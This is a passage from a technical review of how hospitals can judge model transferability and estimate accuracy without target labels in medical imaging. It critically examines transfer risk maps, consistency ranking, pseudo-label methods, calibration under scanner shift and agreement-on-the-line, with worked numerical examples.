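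The network was a standard 2D U-Net, an encoder and decoder with direct links between them. They froze the encoder and retrained only the decoder. Besides plain fine-tuning, they compared the map with two other ways of weighting the loss. Class weighting gives each tissue class its own weight, usually a larger one for rare classes. The other was the group's earlier transferability map, from Tan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Prediction of Model Transferability in Semantic Segmentation Tasks*, which also weights the loss by a transferability score for each pixel. These are the average Dice scores over the 30 pairs:

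| Method | Brain tissue (iSeg) | Brain tumours (FeTS) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.886 | 0.433 |
| Class weighting | 0.890 | 0.436 |
| Earlier transferability map | 0.887 | 0.435 |
| Transfer risk map | 0.902 | 0.452 |

The risk map added 1.6 Dice points for brain tissue and 1.9 for tumours. The paper's reported gains of 1.81% and 4.37% are percentages of the plain fine-tuning score, so the tumour gain looks larger mainly because that score was much lower for tumours.

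The risk map beat plain fine-tuning in 59 of the 60 pairs and tied in the other, while class weighting beat the risk map in only two. Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be luck, although the pairs share images and Duan and colleagues report no repeated runs. The largest gain was 8.3 points, for a model that moved from FLAIR scans in one part of the tumour collection to T2 scans in another.

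The evidence that the map caused the improvement is weaker. The earlier map also weights pixels by transferability, and it added only 0.1 and 0.2 points. Zhang and colleagues found a similarly small gain on street scenes, where weighting by LEEP raised the average overlap score from 57.3 to 57.7. Duan and colleagues argue that earlier weighting methods work poorly on medical images because these images have few classes and a tiny foreground. Their method differs by using steeper weights, which can vary tenfold, and by dividing the loss by the number of foreground pixels.

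Duan and colleagues say that this division keeps easy background pixels from diluting the loss. But the background pixels are still in the sum, so the division changes the balance between batches, not the balance between background and lesion within a batch. A batch with little foreground now produces a larger loss, which might help with small structures even without a map. They report using the same training loss for every method, but they probably mean the basic loss per pixel, since they present the division as part of their own method. They did not test the map and the division separately.

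One sentence in the paper also describes computing transferability from the target's test data. If the map was built with labels from the images later used to measure the Dice score, the gains would be slightly overstated.

The tumour scores are also far below those of the leading models in the multi-hospital test by Zenk and colleagues. The two tests aren't directly comparable, and Duan and colleagues say they were not aiming for the best performance. Still, a two-point gain for a simple network with a frozen encoder may not carry over to the much stronger software that a hospital would use.

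For tumours, the choice of source mattered more than the weighting. The best and worst of the five sources for a tumour target differed by an average of 10 Dice points, both with plain fine-tuning and with the risk map. For brain tissue, the map reduced the average difference from 2.1 points to 1.1, so choosing a poor source made less difference.

### Results with 50 to 400 slices

Duan and colleagues repeated part of the brain tissue test with fewer labelled slices. They transferred one source model, trained to outline cerebrospinal fluid on T1 scans, to the other five tasks. The first row below comes from the main test with the same source and targets:

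| Labelled slices | Plain fine-tuning | Transfer risk map | Gain in Dice points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.884 | 0.897 | 1.3 |
| 400 | 0.870 | 0.890 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.854 | 0.872 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.842 | 0.866 | 2.4 |

The risk map with 50 slices did better than plain fine-tuning with 100, which is useful if an expert has to draw every outline. But the gain varied a lot between tasks. With 50 slices, it was 4.1 points for grey matter on T2 scans and 0.5 for white matter on T1 scans.

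The paper also does not report how many patients the 50 slices came from. A single scan in this collection has at least 144 slices in any direction, so all 50 could come from one person. A hospital with outlines from one or two patients may not see the same benefit.

### Whether it prevented negative transfer

*Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* describes the map as a way to calculate the risk of negative transfer, and Duan and colleagues conclude that their method avoids negative transfer. Their experiments can't establish this, because every method they compare starts from a source model. The results show that one kind of fine-tuning beats another, but not whether any of them beats training on the target data alone.

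The same comparison is missing for individual pixels. A low LEEP means the source model's outputs are poor predictors of the labels at that position. The source may be unsuitable, or the position may be difficult for any model. Duan and colleagues give the folds of the brain's surface as an example of anatomy that transfers badly, but these folds differ from person to person, so a model trained only on target scans would probably do poorly on them too. To find pixels with true negative transfer, a researcher would have to train both a target-only model and a fine-tuned one, then look for places where only the fine-tuned one is wrong.

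Because the encoder is frozen, a larger penalty for confusing two tissues won't help the decoder much if the encoder's features don't distinguish them on the new scans. *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* describes a method called *REFINE*, which keeps the source features frozen but adds a second encoder trained on the target data. The new encoder learns a small correction if the source features are useful, and can learn the whole task if they are not.

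Dong and colleagues did the opposite of Duan and colleagues by designing a method that ignores content that transfers badly. The difference makes sense because Dong and colleagues had no labels for the target images. Without labels to teach it the right answer in a difficult region, a model has to rely mostly on what it learned from the source data, which may be wrong there.

### The map does not show where an unchanged model will fail

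Duan and colleagues did not test whether the risk map can show a hospital which parts of its scans to distrust when it uses a model without fine-tuning. A suitable test would compute the map from one group of labelled patients and check whether the unchanged model's errors on other patients fall mostly in the high-risk areas.

That is doubtful, because LEEP does not penalize systematic mistakes, such as swapped labels. Suppose the target hospital's labels include a strip of tissue that the source hospital's labels leave out. At coordinates where every labelled target image includes the strip, all the labels agree, so LEEP is zero, its best possible score. The map would show the lowest possible risk there, even though the unchanged model is wrong for every patient.

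An uncertainty map is closer to what this hospital needs. It shows how unsure the model is at each pixel of one patient's scan, for example by marking pixels where the probabilities of "lesion" and "healthy" are nearly equal, or where the prediction changes when the image changes slightly. Unlike the transfer risk map, it needs no labels. It also follows the lesion from scan to scan, while the transfer risk map, as defined, is the same for every patient. Zhang and colleagues' network keeps the two kinds of information separate and concentrates on regions where transferability and the model's confidence are both low.

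Uncertainty maps have the opposite weakness, because a model can be confidently wrong. A pixel with a 99% probability of being healthy looks safe on the map even if it is part of a tumour. Statistical guarantees don't remove this problem at a new hospital. Conformal risk control uses labelled cases to limit the average share of a structure that a model misses, but it assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) reports that this assumption fails for outlines of retinal blood vessels across three image collections from different cameras and populations.

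## Ranking models without labels from the new hospital

A hospital with a new scanner may have thousands of scans and no expert labels for any of them. It can still run every candidate on these scans and look for signs of trouble, such as outlines that change when the image becomes slightly noisier. Each method depends on its own assumption about how the sign relates to accuracy:

| Method | What it needs besides unlabelled target images | Assumption |
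|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Each model's outputs | Wrong predictions change more easily than right ones |
| Transfer Score | Each model's features and final layer | A good model's features form clusters that match the classes |
| Pseudo-label discrepancy | Each model's features and labelled source images | The disease looks similar at both hospitals |
| Agreement | Many models adapted to the target | The models' average prediction is mostly right |
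| Weighting of source models | Several source models to adapt | The more suitable models can be recognised from their features or outputs |

### Counting the pixels that change

Talks and Kreshuk (2025), in *Ranking pre-trained segmentation models for zero-shot transferability*, proposed ranking segmentation models by the stability of their outlines. Talks, Marchesini and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift*, extended the method and tested it on more models. It works as follows:

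1. Run a model on a target image and store its outline.
2. Disturb the image slightly, for example by adding random noise or changing the contrast, and run the model again. A user with access to the network's layers can instead leave the image alone and switch off some of the features at random, which is called dropout.
3. Take the pixels that are foreground in at least one of the two outlines, and count how many of them changed.
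4. Divide the changed pixels by all the pixels from step 3 and subtract the result from 1. This is the consistency for that image.
5. Take the median over the images, and rank the models by it.

Suppose an image is a row of ten pixels, and an expert would mark pixels 3 to 6 as lesion. The hospital doesn't have the expert's outline, so it can't compute the last column:

| Model | First outline | Outline with noise | Changed | Foreground in either | Consistency | Dice of first outline |
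|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3–6 | 3–5 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Q | 4–7 | 5–9 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Consistency ranks the two models correctly. Including the background in the calculation would give scores of 0.9 and 0.7. On a real scan, where nearly every pixel is background, it would give all the models scores close to 1.

A network labels a pixel according to which side of a decision boundary its features fall on. Talks and colleagues argue that if a model suits the new images, most pixels lie far from the boundary, so a small disturbance rarely changes their labels. The disturbance used in the method doesn't have to resemble the real difference between the hospitals.

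A "soft" version uses the model's probabilities. An unchanged pixel with a lesion probability of 0.9 the first time and 0.6 the second counts as √(0.9 × 0.6), or 0.73, instead of 1. This uses more information but depends on the probabilities being realistic, and they often become less so at a new hospital. A third version handles tasks such as separating touching cells, where the cells are numbered arbitrarily. It checks whether pairs of pixels that belonged to the same cell still do after the disturbance.

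### Results on microscope images and dental CT

In the first tests, Talks and Kreshuk reported a perfect tau of 1 on all four of their mitochondria datasets. But they had only three models to rank on each, and a random ranking of three models is perfect one time in six. Talks and colleagues later used up to 15 models per dataset for mitochondria and seven for cell nuclei. These are the average taus over four target datasets for each task, with direct transfer as the reference ranking:

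| Score | Needs target labels? | Mitochondria | Nuclei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with noise | No | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Consistency with dropout | No | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Transfer Score | No | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| LEEP | Yes | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| NLEEP | Yes | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| GBC | Yes | 0.39 | −0.13 |
| H-score with shrinkage | Yes | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| LogME | Yes | 0.08 | −0.20 |
| CC-FV | Yes | −0.11 | −0.03 |

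Consistency did better than every labelled score except LEEP. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the labelled scores, because they are meant to predict performance after fine-tuning. LEEP probably did well because it compares a model's predictions with the labels, which is close to measuring performance. A hospital with outlines wouldn't need LEEP for direct transfer, since it could compute the Dice score directly.

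The researchers also fine-tuned the mitochondria models, and none of the scores that use labels reliably predicted how the fine-tuned models ranked. LEEP's tau, for example, ranged from −0.09 to 0.56 across the four datasets. They report no such test of the consistency score, so there is no evidence yet that it can be used to choose a model for fine-tuning.

The most relevant test for a hospital used ToothFairy2, a public challenge on outlining 42 structures in dental CT scans of the jaw. The test set has 50 scans from a different institution and different machines. All but one of the candidate models were trained on the challenge's training data, so the test mainly compared network designs. Averaged over all structures, tau was 0.90 with noise as the disturbance and 1.00 with a change in the brightness curve, compared with 0.33 for the Transfer Score. Tau varied by structure. With noise,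 it was 1.00 for the teeth but 0.52 for the lower jawbone.

These numbers are less exact than they look. The overall tau ranged from 0.53 to 1.00 across the nine settings that Talks and colleagues tried. They list eight candidate models, but a tau of 0.90 is impossible with eight models unless some of them tie, though it is possible with seven. The comparisons may therefore not all include the same models.

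The strength of the disturbance usually made little difference to tau, but very weak or very strong disturbances sometimes lowered it. On one nuclei dataset, tau was 0.14 with the weakest noise and 0.81 with the strongest. In a test on separating individual nuclei, it fell from 1.00 to 0.00 when the share of dropped features rose from 40% to 50%. A hospital can't compute tau without labels, but it can recognise a clearly unsuitable setting from the models' scores. If the disturbance is too weak, all the models score close to 1, and if it is too strong, even the good ones score very low.

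### Collapsed models and stable mistakes

A third model that marked all ten pixels in the example as lesion, with or without noise, would have a consistency of 1 because no pixel changes. It would rank above model P, although its Dice would be only 0.57. On the scan described earlier, with 5,000 lesion voxels among 4.1 million, marking every voxel as lesion would give a Dice of 0.002. Talks and colleagues call this mode collapse and saw it mainly among models that performed poorly.

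A model can also collapse by marking nothing. The formula then divides zero by zero, so the software needs a rule for this case. A hospital can easily spot both kinds of collapse by looking at a few outlines. Talks and colleagues suggest an automatic check that compares each model's predictions with the other models' predictions.

A model that consistently outlines the wrong structure is harder to notice. In the example, a model that marks pixels 8 to 10 both times has a consistency of 1 and a Dice of zero. When the researchers moved models from rat brain tissue to the nerve cord of a fruit fly, one model kept marking objects that looked like mitochondria but were not. On the image they show, it had a consistency of 0.913 but a Dice of only 0.622. Cellpose-SAM, a general-purpose cell model, sometimes outlined the nucleus instead of the whole cell, again with high consistency.

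The rat model had also been adapted with Mean Teacher, which trains a network to make consistent predictions on unlabelled target images. This can reinforce mistakes the network makes consistently, and it makes consistency a worse guide because the training has already optimised it. After Mean Teacher, the tau for the soft version was 0.21 on the fruit fly images, compared with 0.64 to 0.78 on the other three datasets. The fruit fly tau was 0.39 after a simpler method that only updates the network's normalisation statistics. Both fruit fly results are very rough because only two image slices were left for testing after adaptation.

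Differences in labelling practice cause the same problem. A stroke model may leave out enlarged ventricles every time, even if the target hospital's experts would include them.

High consistency is therefore weak evidence that a model is good, and a model's consistency value is not an estimate of its accuracy. Low consistency seems to be a useful warning, since Talks and colleagues never saw a model with low consistency and high performance.

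### Transfer Score

*Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?* (2023) introduced the Transfer Score for choosing among models already adapted to unlabelled target images. The score combines three measurements.

*Uniformity* describes the network's final layer. If this layer favours one class, the model will probably predict that class too often at the target.

The *Hopkins statistic* measures whether the target images' features form clusters. It compares a random sample of these features with an equal number of random positions in the feature space. In its simplest form, it is calculated by adding up the distances from the sampled features to their nearest neighbours, doing the same for the random positions, and dividing the second sum by the total of both. If the sums are 10 and 30, the statistic is 30/40, or 0.75. Features without clusters give about 0.5, and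 tight clusters give values close to 1. *Detecting Thermodynamic Phase Transition via Explainable Machine Learning of Photoemission Spectroscopy* (2024), a physics paper, used the statistic with a 5% sample to tune a model.

*Mutual information* is high when a model's predictions are confident for each image and differ between images. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If a model gives half the patients a 90% probability of disease and the other half 10%, the first term is 0.693 and the second is 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.368. For a collapsed model, which gives every patient the same output, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. Including this measure therefore gives the Transfer Score some protection against collapse, which consistency alone does not provide.

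However, mutual information is also higher for models that predict the classes in equal numbers. In a screening programme where 1% of patients have the disease, a perfect and fully confident model scores 0.056, while a model that confidently labels half the patients as sick scores 0.693.

Talks and colleagues attribute the Transfer Score's poor results in segmentation to its assumption that features form clusters. Training for segmentation usually rewards correct outlines and doesn't force the features of each tissue into a compact group. When they turned one of the mitochondria datasets into a classification task, by asking only whether a patch contained a mitochondrion, feature-based scores generally worked much better. The Transfer Score also has to store the probability of every class at every voxel, which took more than 200 GB for ToothFairy2.

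### Pseudo-label discrepancy

A hospital that can get labelled images from a source hospital has another option for classification. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, used such images to test whether a model sorts the target patients well. They built on SUDO, an earlier framework for checking a clinical AI system without labels. For pneumonia on chest X-rays, the method works as follows:

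1. Run the model on the target X-rays and divide them into equal groups, from the lowest predicted probability of pneumonia to the highest.
2. Take one group and pretend that all its patients are healthy. Add the same number of source patients with pneumonia, train a simple classifier to separate the two, and measure its AUROC on other labelled source patients.
3. Pretend instead that everyone in the group has pneumonia, add healthy source patients, and train and test a second classifier.
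4. Subtract the second AUROC from the first. A large difference in either direction suggests that the group contains mostly one kind of patient.
5. Average the sizes of the differences, starting with the most extreme groups and adding the others towards the middle. The area under the resulting curve is the model's score.

The pretended labels are called pseudo-labels. Suppose everyone in a group is healthy. The first classifier learns from correct labels and might reach an AUROC of 0.85, while the second compares healthy patients with other healthy patients and might get 0.50, a difference of 0.35. If half the group has pneumonia, both assumptions are equally wrong, and both classifiers might reach 0.70. A good model produces mostly pure groups, especially at the extremes, so its score is high.

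The score ignores the direction of the differences. A model that gave the sickest patients the lowest probabilities would produce equally pure groups and get the same score as a perfect model. A hospital should also check the signs of the differences, where it would see the mistake.

The classifiers might also learn to recognise the hospital, because they always compare target images with source images. The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues showed how easily a network can tell which hospital took an X-ray. A classifier that learned this would be useless on the test images, which all come from the source, so both AUROCs would be close to 0.5 even for a pure group.

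### Six chest X-ray models

Larrea and colleagues ranked six foundation models on pneumonia in PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays. Five of the models were trained on medical images and text, and the sixth was CLIP, a general-purpose model. The labelled source images came from three American collections, so the study covered three shifts between hospitals.

They used each model in two ways. In the zero-shot version, the model compares an X-ray with written descriptions of pneumonia and of its absence. In the trained version, they trained a small classifier on the model's features, using the source labels. As a baseline, they ranked the models by their AUROC on held-out source patients, which takes much less work.

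They judged the rankings by Spearman's correlation, which for n models is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1)).

Pseudo-label discrepancy reached a Spearman correlation of at most 0.943, which is the value for a ranking of six models that is correct except for two swapped neighbours (1 − 12/210). Kendall's tau for that ranking is 0.87, and a random ranking would do at least as well one time in 120.

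| Labelled source | Zero-shot, discrepancy | Zero-shot, source AUROC | Trained, discrepancy | Trained, source AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.714 to 0.886 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| NIH | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.829 |
| CheXpert | 0.943 | 0.886 | 0.943 | 0.943 |

The correlation was lowest, at 0.714, with 10 or 20 groups, and was 0.886 with five. A correlation of 0.714 would result, for example, from swapping the first and third models and two adjacent models lower in the ranking.

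The simple baseline was better in three of the six comparisons, tied in one and worse in two. The results are not independent, because all three shifts share a target and the same six models. In the trained version, general-purpose CLIP came last every time, which was probably the easiest part of the ranking to get right.

Larrea and colleagues recommend the method mainly for hospitals with few labelled source images. When they kept only 100 held-out NIH images, its average correlation was 0.911, compared with 0.749 for the baseline. With 50 images, it beat the baseline on all three shifts. But they reduced only the number of test images, and the method still had about 3,800 labelled NIH images for training. The results therefore don't show how it would perform if labelled training images were scarce too.

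The PadChest images were selected so that the share of pneumonia cases matched the source data. The method doesn't require this matching, and a hospital without labels couldn't do it. It is therefore unclear whether the ranking would hold if pneumonia were more or less common at the new hospital than in the source data.

### Agreement among adapted models

The hospital may also want to adapt a model before using it. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network on labelled source images and unlabelled target images so that it works better on the target. Many algorithms exist, each with its own settings, and performance can vary a lot between them and during training. Without target labels, the hospital will find it hard to know which version to keep.

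Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, treated the choice as a vote. For each shift between datasets, they trained networks with nine algorithms and saved 150 versions per algorithm, which gave 1,350 candidates. They then chose one as follows:

1. Compute 13 existing label-free scores, including the Transfer Score, for every candidate.
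2. Let each score nominate its best candidate within each algorithm. This gives 117 nominations, and a candidate can receive several.
3. Average the nominated candidates' probabilities for each target image, and take the most likely class as the reference label.
4. Select the candidate that agrees most with the reference labels, giving each class equal weight.

If the reference labels 10 patients as sick and 90 as healthy, and a candidate agrees on 8 of the 10 and 81 of the 90, its agreement is (0.8 + 0.9)/2, or 0.85.

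They tested the method on five shifts between collections of brain MRI scans, where the task was recognising Alzheimer's disease, and two between collections of chest X-rays. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on sick patients and on healthy ones, so a model that gives everyone the same answer gets 50%.

| How the candidate was chosen | Average balanced accuracy |
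|---|---|
| Best single label-free score (DEV-N) | 81.5% |
| Agreement, with nominations from one pool of all algorithms | 81.7% |
| Agreement with the average of all candidates | 83.0% |
| Agreement, with nominations within each algorithm | 84.5% |
| Best candidate, chosen with target labels | 90.8% |

The full method came first among the label-free choices on five of the seven shifts. Comparing each candidate with the average of all candidates, without any nominations, achieved about half of the full method's advantage over DEV-N.

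The remaining gap of about six points may overstate the real difference. The brain MRI test sets had only around 100 patients, so chance probably inflated the best score among the 1,350 candidates somewhat.

Nominating within each algorithm matters because some algorithms optimise almost the same quantity that a score measures, much as Mean Teacher raises consistency. Their candidates then look good on that score whether or not they are accurate. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, a larger study of eleven shifts, that many scores stopped working when used to compare different algorithms. On one brain MRI shift, the error on source images had a Spearman correlation of 0.57 with target accuracy within a single algorithm, but −0.04 among the leading candidates from all the algorithms.

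A score that ranked the models with the most confident predictions highest did even worse. On two of the brain MRI shifts, its top-ranked model always had a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%, as a collapsed model would.

### When the majority is wrong

The agreement method fails if the candidates make the same mistakes, as probably happened in one case in the larger study. Xiong and colleagues also tested the averaged predictions of the nominated candidates as an ensemble. This ensemble is built the same way as the agreement method's reference, so its accuracy shows how good the reference is.

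On the six shifts where both studies used the same type of network, the ensemble averaged 86.3% accuracy and the single model chosen by agreement averaged 85.0%. To use the ensemble, however, the hospital would have to run dozens of networks for every patient.

However, on a shift from one public chest X-ray collection (CRD) to another (LDD), the ensemble's balanced accuracy was only 55.1%. The best candidate reached 82.9%, and the model selected using the best single score reached 74.9%. A model chosen for its agreement with that ensemble would probably have been poor. The seven shifts in the agreement study do not include this one, but they do include the reverse, from LDD to CRD, where the ensemble reached 81.3%.

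The method also takes a lot of training time. On brain MRI, one training run took 6 to 15 hours, so training nine algorithms with three settings each would take 27 runs, or 162 to 405 hours in total. The hospital also needs the labelled source images to train the models.

### Weighting several source models

If source hospitals can share only their trained models, the target hospital can combine several of them instead of choosing one. *Transferability-Guided Multi-Source Model Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation* (Yang, Liu and Yuan, 2023) proposed a label-free metric for weighting each source model during adaptation.

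Suppose three source models give a pixel lesion probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. With equal weights, the average is 0.53, so the pixel is labeled "lesion". If the metric indicates that the first model is a poor match for the target, and the weights become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is 0.46 and the label changes to "healthy". Adaptation methods often train the new model on pseudo-labels like this one, so a bad choice of weights can mean training it on wrong labels.

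Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminability and Transferability Estimation*, developed another way to set the weights, for adaptation in general. Their method, DATE, checks whether each target image lies in a dense region of the feature space where the model's predictions are fairly certain, which suggests that the model can separate the classes there. It also estimates how similar the source and target data are, without access to the source images. An extra term in the training loss encourages a reasonable spread of weight across the models. Han and colleagues report better results than earlier methods for combining source models.

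Weighting the source models is less sensitive to errors than choosing a single model, because a moderately wrong weight may leave most of the pseudo-labels unchanged. But a model that makes wrong predictions with high confidence may get a large weight. Weighting also can't correct a mistake that all the source models share, such as missing a structure that every source hospital left out of its outlines.

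## Estimating one model's accuracy without labels

Once a hospital has picked a model, it still needs to know whether the model is accurate enough to use, which it can't learn from a ranking or a consistency score. Several other methods estimate accuracy or Dice from unlabelled target scans, usually with the help of labelled source scans. All of them rely on an assumption about how the source and target hospitals differ, and any better method would need one too.

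### The same images can have different right answers

Suppose two hospitals have the same 100 chest X-rays. Fifteen show a faint shadow that radiologists at the first hospital call normal and radiologists at the second call pneumonia. If a model classifies all 15 as normal and is right on 90 of the 100 X-rays at the first hospital, it is right on only 75 at the second. A label-free method receives the same images and predictions from both hospitals, so it must give both the same accuracy estimate. That estimate will be off by at least 7.5 percentage points at one of them.

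*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, the source data and the target images determine the target accuracy only if some assumption about the shift also fixes P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the image, at the target. Anyone who knew P(Y | X) could also build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy and finding that classifier are in general equally hard.

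The problem doesn't go away when both hospitals follow the same labelling rules. In another invented example, half the source patients have pneumonia. A shadow appears on 90% of the sick patients' films and 30% of the healthy patients' films, and the model calls every film with a shadow sick. It is right 80% of the time. At the target hospital, the share of films with a shadow is 36%, down from 60% at the source. There are at least two possible explanations:

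| What stayed the same | Kind of shift | Share of target patients who are sick | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often sick and healthy patients have a shadow | Prevalence shift | 10% | 72% |
| How likely a patient with a shadow is to be sick | Covariate shift | 35% | 83% |

Both accuracies come from reweighting the labelled source films. Under prevalence shift, the model is right on 90% of sick patients and 70% of healthy ones, so its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72. Under covariate shift, 75% of patients with a shadow are sick and 87.5% of those without one are healthy, as at the source, so its accuracy is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875 = 0.83.

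Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that if a method is right under one kind of shift, it must be wrong under the other. The images alone can't show which shift applies, but outside knowledge sometimes can, for instance if the hospital's records suggest that about one patient in ten has pneumonia.

### Average confidence

A classifier's confidence on an image is the highest probability it gives to any class. The simplest estimate of its accuracy is its average confidence over the target images. If a model's confidence on four images is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its estimated accuracy is 75%.

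This works if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right on about 90% of the images to which it assigns 90% confidence. A model calibrated at the source may not be calibrated at the target. In the pneumonia example, a calibrated source model would have 75% confidence on films with a shadow and 87.5% on the others. Its average confidence at the target would be 83%, which equals its accuracy under covariate shift but is 11 points too high under prevalence shift.

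Neural networks are also often overconfident even on source images. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. T is chosen using labelled source images. If the raw outputs of a two-class network differ by 3, setting T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.82 without changing the predicted class. A simpler correction is to subtract a constant from the model's average confidence at the target. If its average confidence at the source is 90% and its accuracy there is 80%, the hospital subtracts 10 points.

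### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed counting confident predictions instead of averaging the confidence:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled source images that it was not trained on.
2. Find the cut-off that this share of the source images exceeds. If the accuracy is 80%, the cut-off is the confidence that 80% of the images exceed.
3. Count the target images above the same cut-off. If 60 of 100 scans exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 60%.

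The method doesn't require every prediction above the cut-off to be right. It requires the wrong predictions above the cut-off to be as numerous as the right ones below it, so that the two cancel out. Step 2 guarantees this at the source, but nothing guarantees it at the target. Here are invented results for 100 source images and two possible sets of 100 target images:

| | Source | Target, method works | Target, confident errors |
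|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off and right | 70 | 48 | 38 |
| Above the cut-off and wrong | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Below the cut-off and right | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Below the cut-off and wrong | 10 | 28 | 28 |
| Estimated accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 60% | 50% |

In the last column, the new scanner has made the model confidently wrong on ten more scans. The number of scans above the cut-off is still 60, so the estimate is ten points too high.

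General overconfidence doesn't distort this estimate, as it does average confidence. If the model's confidence is inflated by the same amount at both hospitals, the cut-off rises too and the count doesn't change. Garg and colleagues report estimation errors two to four times smaller than those of earlier methods, on benchmarks that were mostly everyday photographs.

### Calibration at a new hospital

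*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) shows that a model's confidence can be badly misleading after a change of equipment. Sharma and Tapadiva trained a simple classifier on the unchanged features of each of 15 pre-trained networks to recognise five types of white blood cell. The training images came from one microscope system, and the test images came from three other collections made with different equipment, including a smartphone attached to a microscope in one of them.

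On new images from the source, the classifiers were almost perfect, with F1 scores of 0.98 or higher. On the other collections, F1 fell by 34% to 72%. Sharma and Tapadiva measured calibration by the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. These are the averages over all networks and targets:

| Images and correction | Expected calibration error |
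|---|---|
| Source | 0.004 |
| Target, no correction | 0.35 |
| Target, temperature from source labels | 0.32 |
| Target, temperature from target labels | 0.07 |

When every group is overconfident, this error equals average confidence minus accuracy. That seems roughly true here, so a hospital relying on average confidence would have overestimated accuracy by about 35 points. Temperature scaling with source labels hardly helped because the classifiers were already calibrated on the source data, so the best T was close to 1. Using the source temperature and rescaling the features with statistics from the unlabelled target images reduced the error to 0.25, which is still far too high for a useful estimate.

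The collections may also differ in staining and in how experts labelled the cells, so the equipment may not be the only cause of the decline. Still, perfect calibration at the source is clearly weak evidence of good calibration elsewhere.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, a larger study covering more kinds of medical image, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks. Four were medical: breast density on mammograms from different machines, disease on chest X-rays from two American collections, diabetic eye disease in three countries, and cancer in tissue slides from different hospitals. Models fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated at the target than models trained from scratch. This is consistent with the blood-cell results, because a better-calibrated model can still be poorly calibrated, and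 Sharma and Tapadiva did not fine-tune their networks.

In one of the most effective corrections, Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to the medical task, to the labelled source images used for calibration. They labelled each photograph as equally likely to belong to every class. About one photograph for every ten source images was usually enough to improve calibration at the target.

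The photographs probably help by pushing the temperature up, which makes the model less confident in all its predictions. That is useful when the model is overconfident at the target, but Roschewitz and colleagues found that it often made calibration worse at the source. How much the confidence should drop depends on the shift, and the texture photographs contain no information about the shift. The photographs also often did harm when the researchers averaged the predictions of three models. For such ensembles, calibrating each model on ordinary source images before averaging worked better.

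### Agreement-on-the-line

A hospital with several models can compare their predictions instead of relying on their confidence. Earlier work found that if researchers plot the source accuracy of many models against their target accuracy, the points often fall close to a straight line, but drawing this line requires target labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead measured agreement, the share of images on which two neural networks predict the same class, which doesn't require labels. They found that plotting source agreement against target agreement for many pairs of networks often gives almost the same line.

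Suppose pairs of models that agree on 90% of source images agree on 80% of target images, and pairs that agree on 80% of source images agree on 65% of target images. The line through these points is

target = 1.5 × source − 55.

A model with a source accuracy of 84% would then have an estimated target accuracy of 1.5 × 84 − 55 = 71%. In practice, Baek and colleagues first transform the percentages to make the line straighter. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to foundation models.

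The method has a partial check. If the agreement points are widely scattered, the hospital knows not to trust the estimate. On six of the eight main datasets, the line explained at least 97% of the variation in agreement. Where the linear pattern held, the estimates were off by at most two percentage points on average.

The only medical dataset among the eight, a set of cancer tissue images from several hospitals, was one of the two where the line failed. The line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% in agreement. The check would have worked in this case, but the hospital would still have had no reliable estimate.

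The check can also give false reassurance. If the target hospital labels images differently, the models' predictions and their agreement don't change, so the points can form a perfect line while the estimate is badly wrong. Similarly, if every model calls all the target patients healthy, every pair agrees on 100% of the images. Baek and colleagues had at least 50 models for each dataset, and usually more than 150. The hospital with four stroke models has only six pairs, which is very few for fitting a line.

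Sharma and Tapadiva tried a simplified version on the blood cells. They multiplied each network's source accuracy by its agreement with the other networks at the target, divided by its agreement with them at the source. With equal numbers of each cell type, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the true F1 scores. They did not report how far the estimates were from the true values. They also did not test the method with realistic proportions of cell types, which caused another label-free score in the same study to fail.

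### Reverse classification accuracy

Segmentation allows a different kind of test, because a single outline contains enough information to train a crude model. Valindria and colleagues introduced reverse classification accuracy in 2017. As *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes it, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on a new scan and treat its outline as if it were correct.
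2. Train a second model on only this scan and outline.
3. Apply the second model to reference scans that experts have already outlined, and compute the Dice score for each.
4. Take the highest of these scores as the estimated Dice for the new scan.

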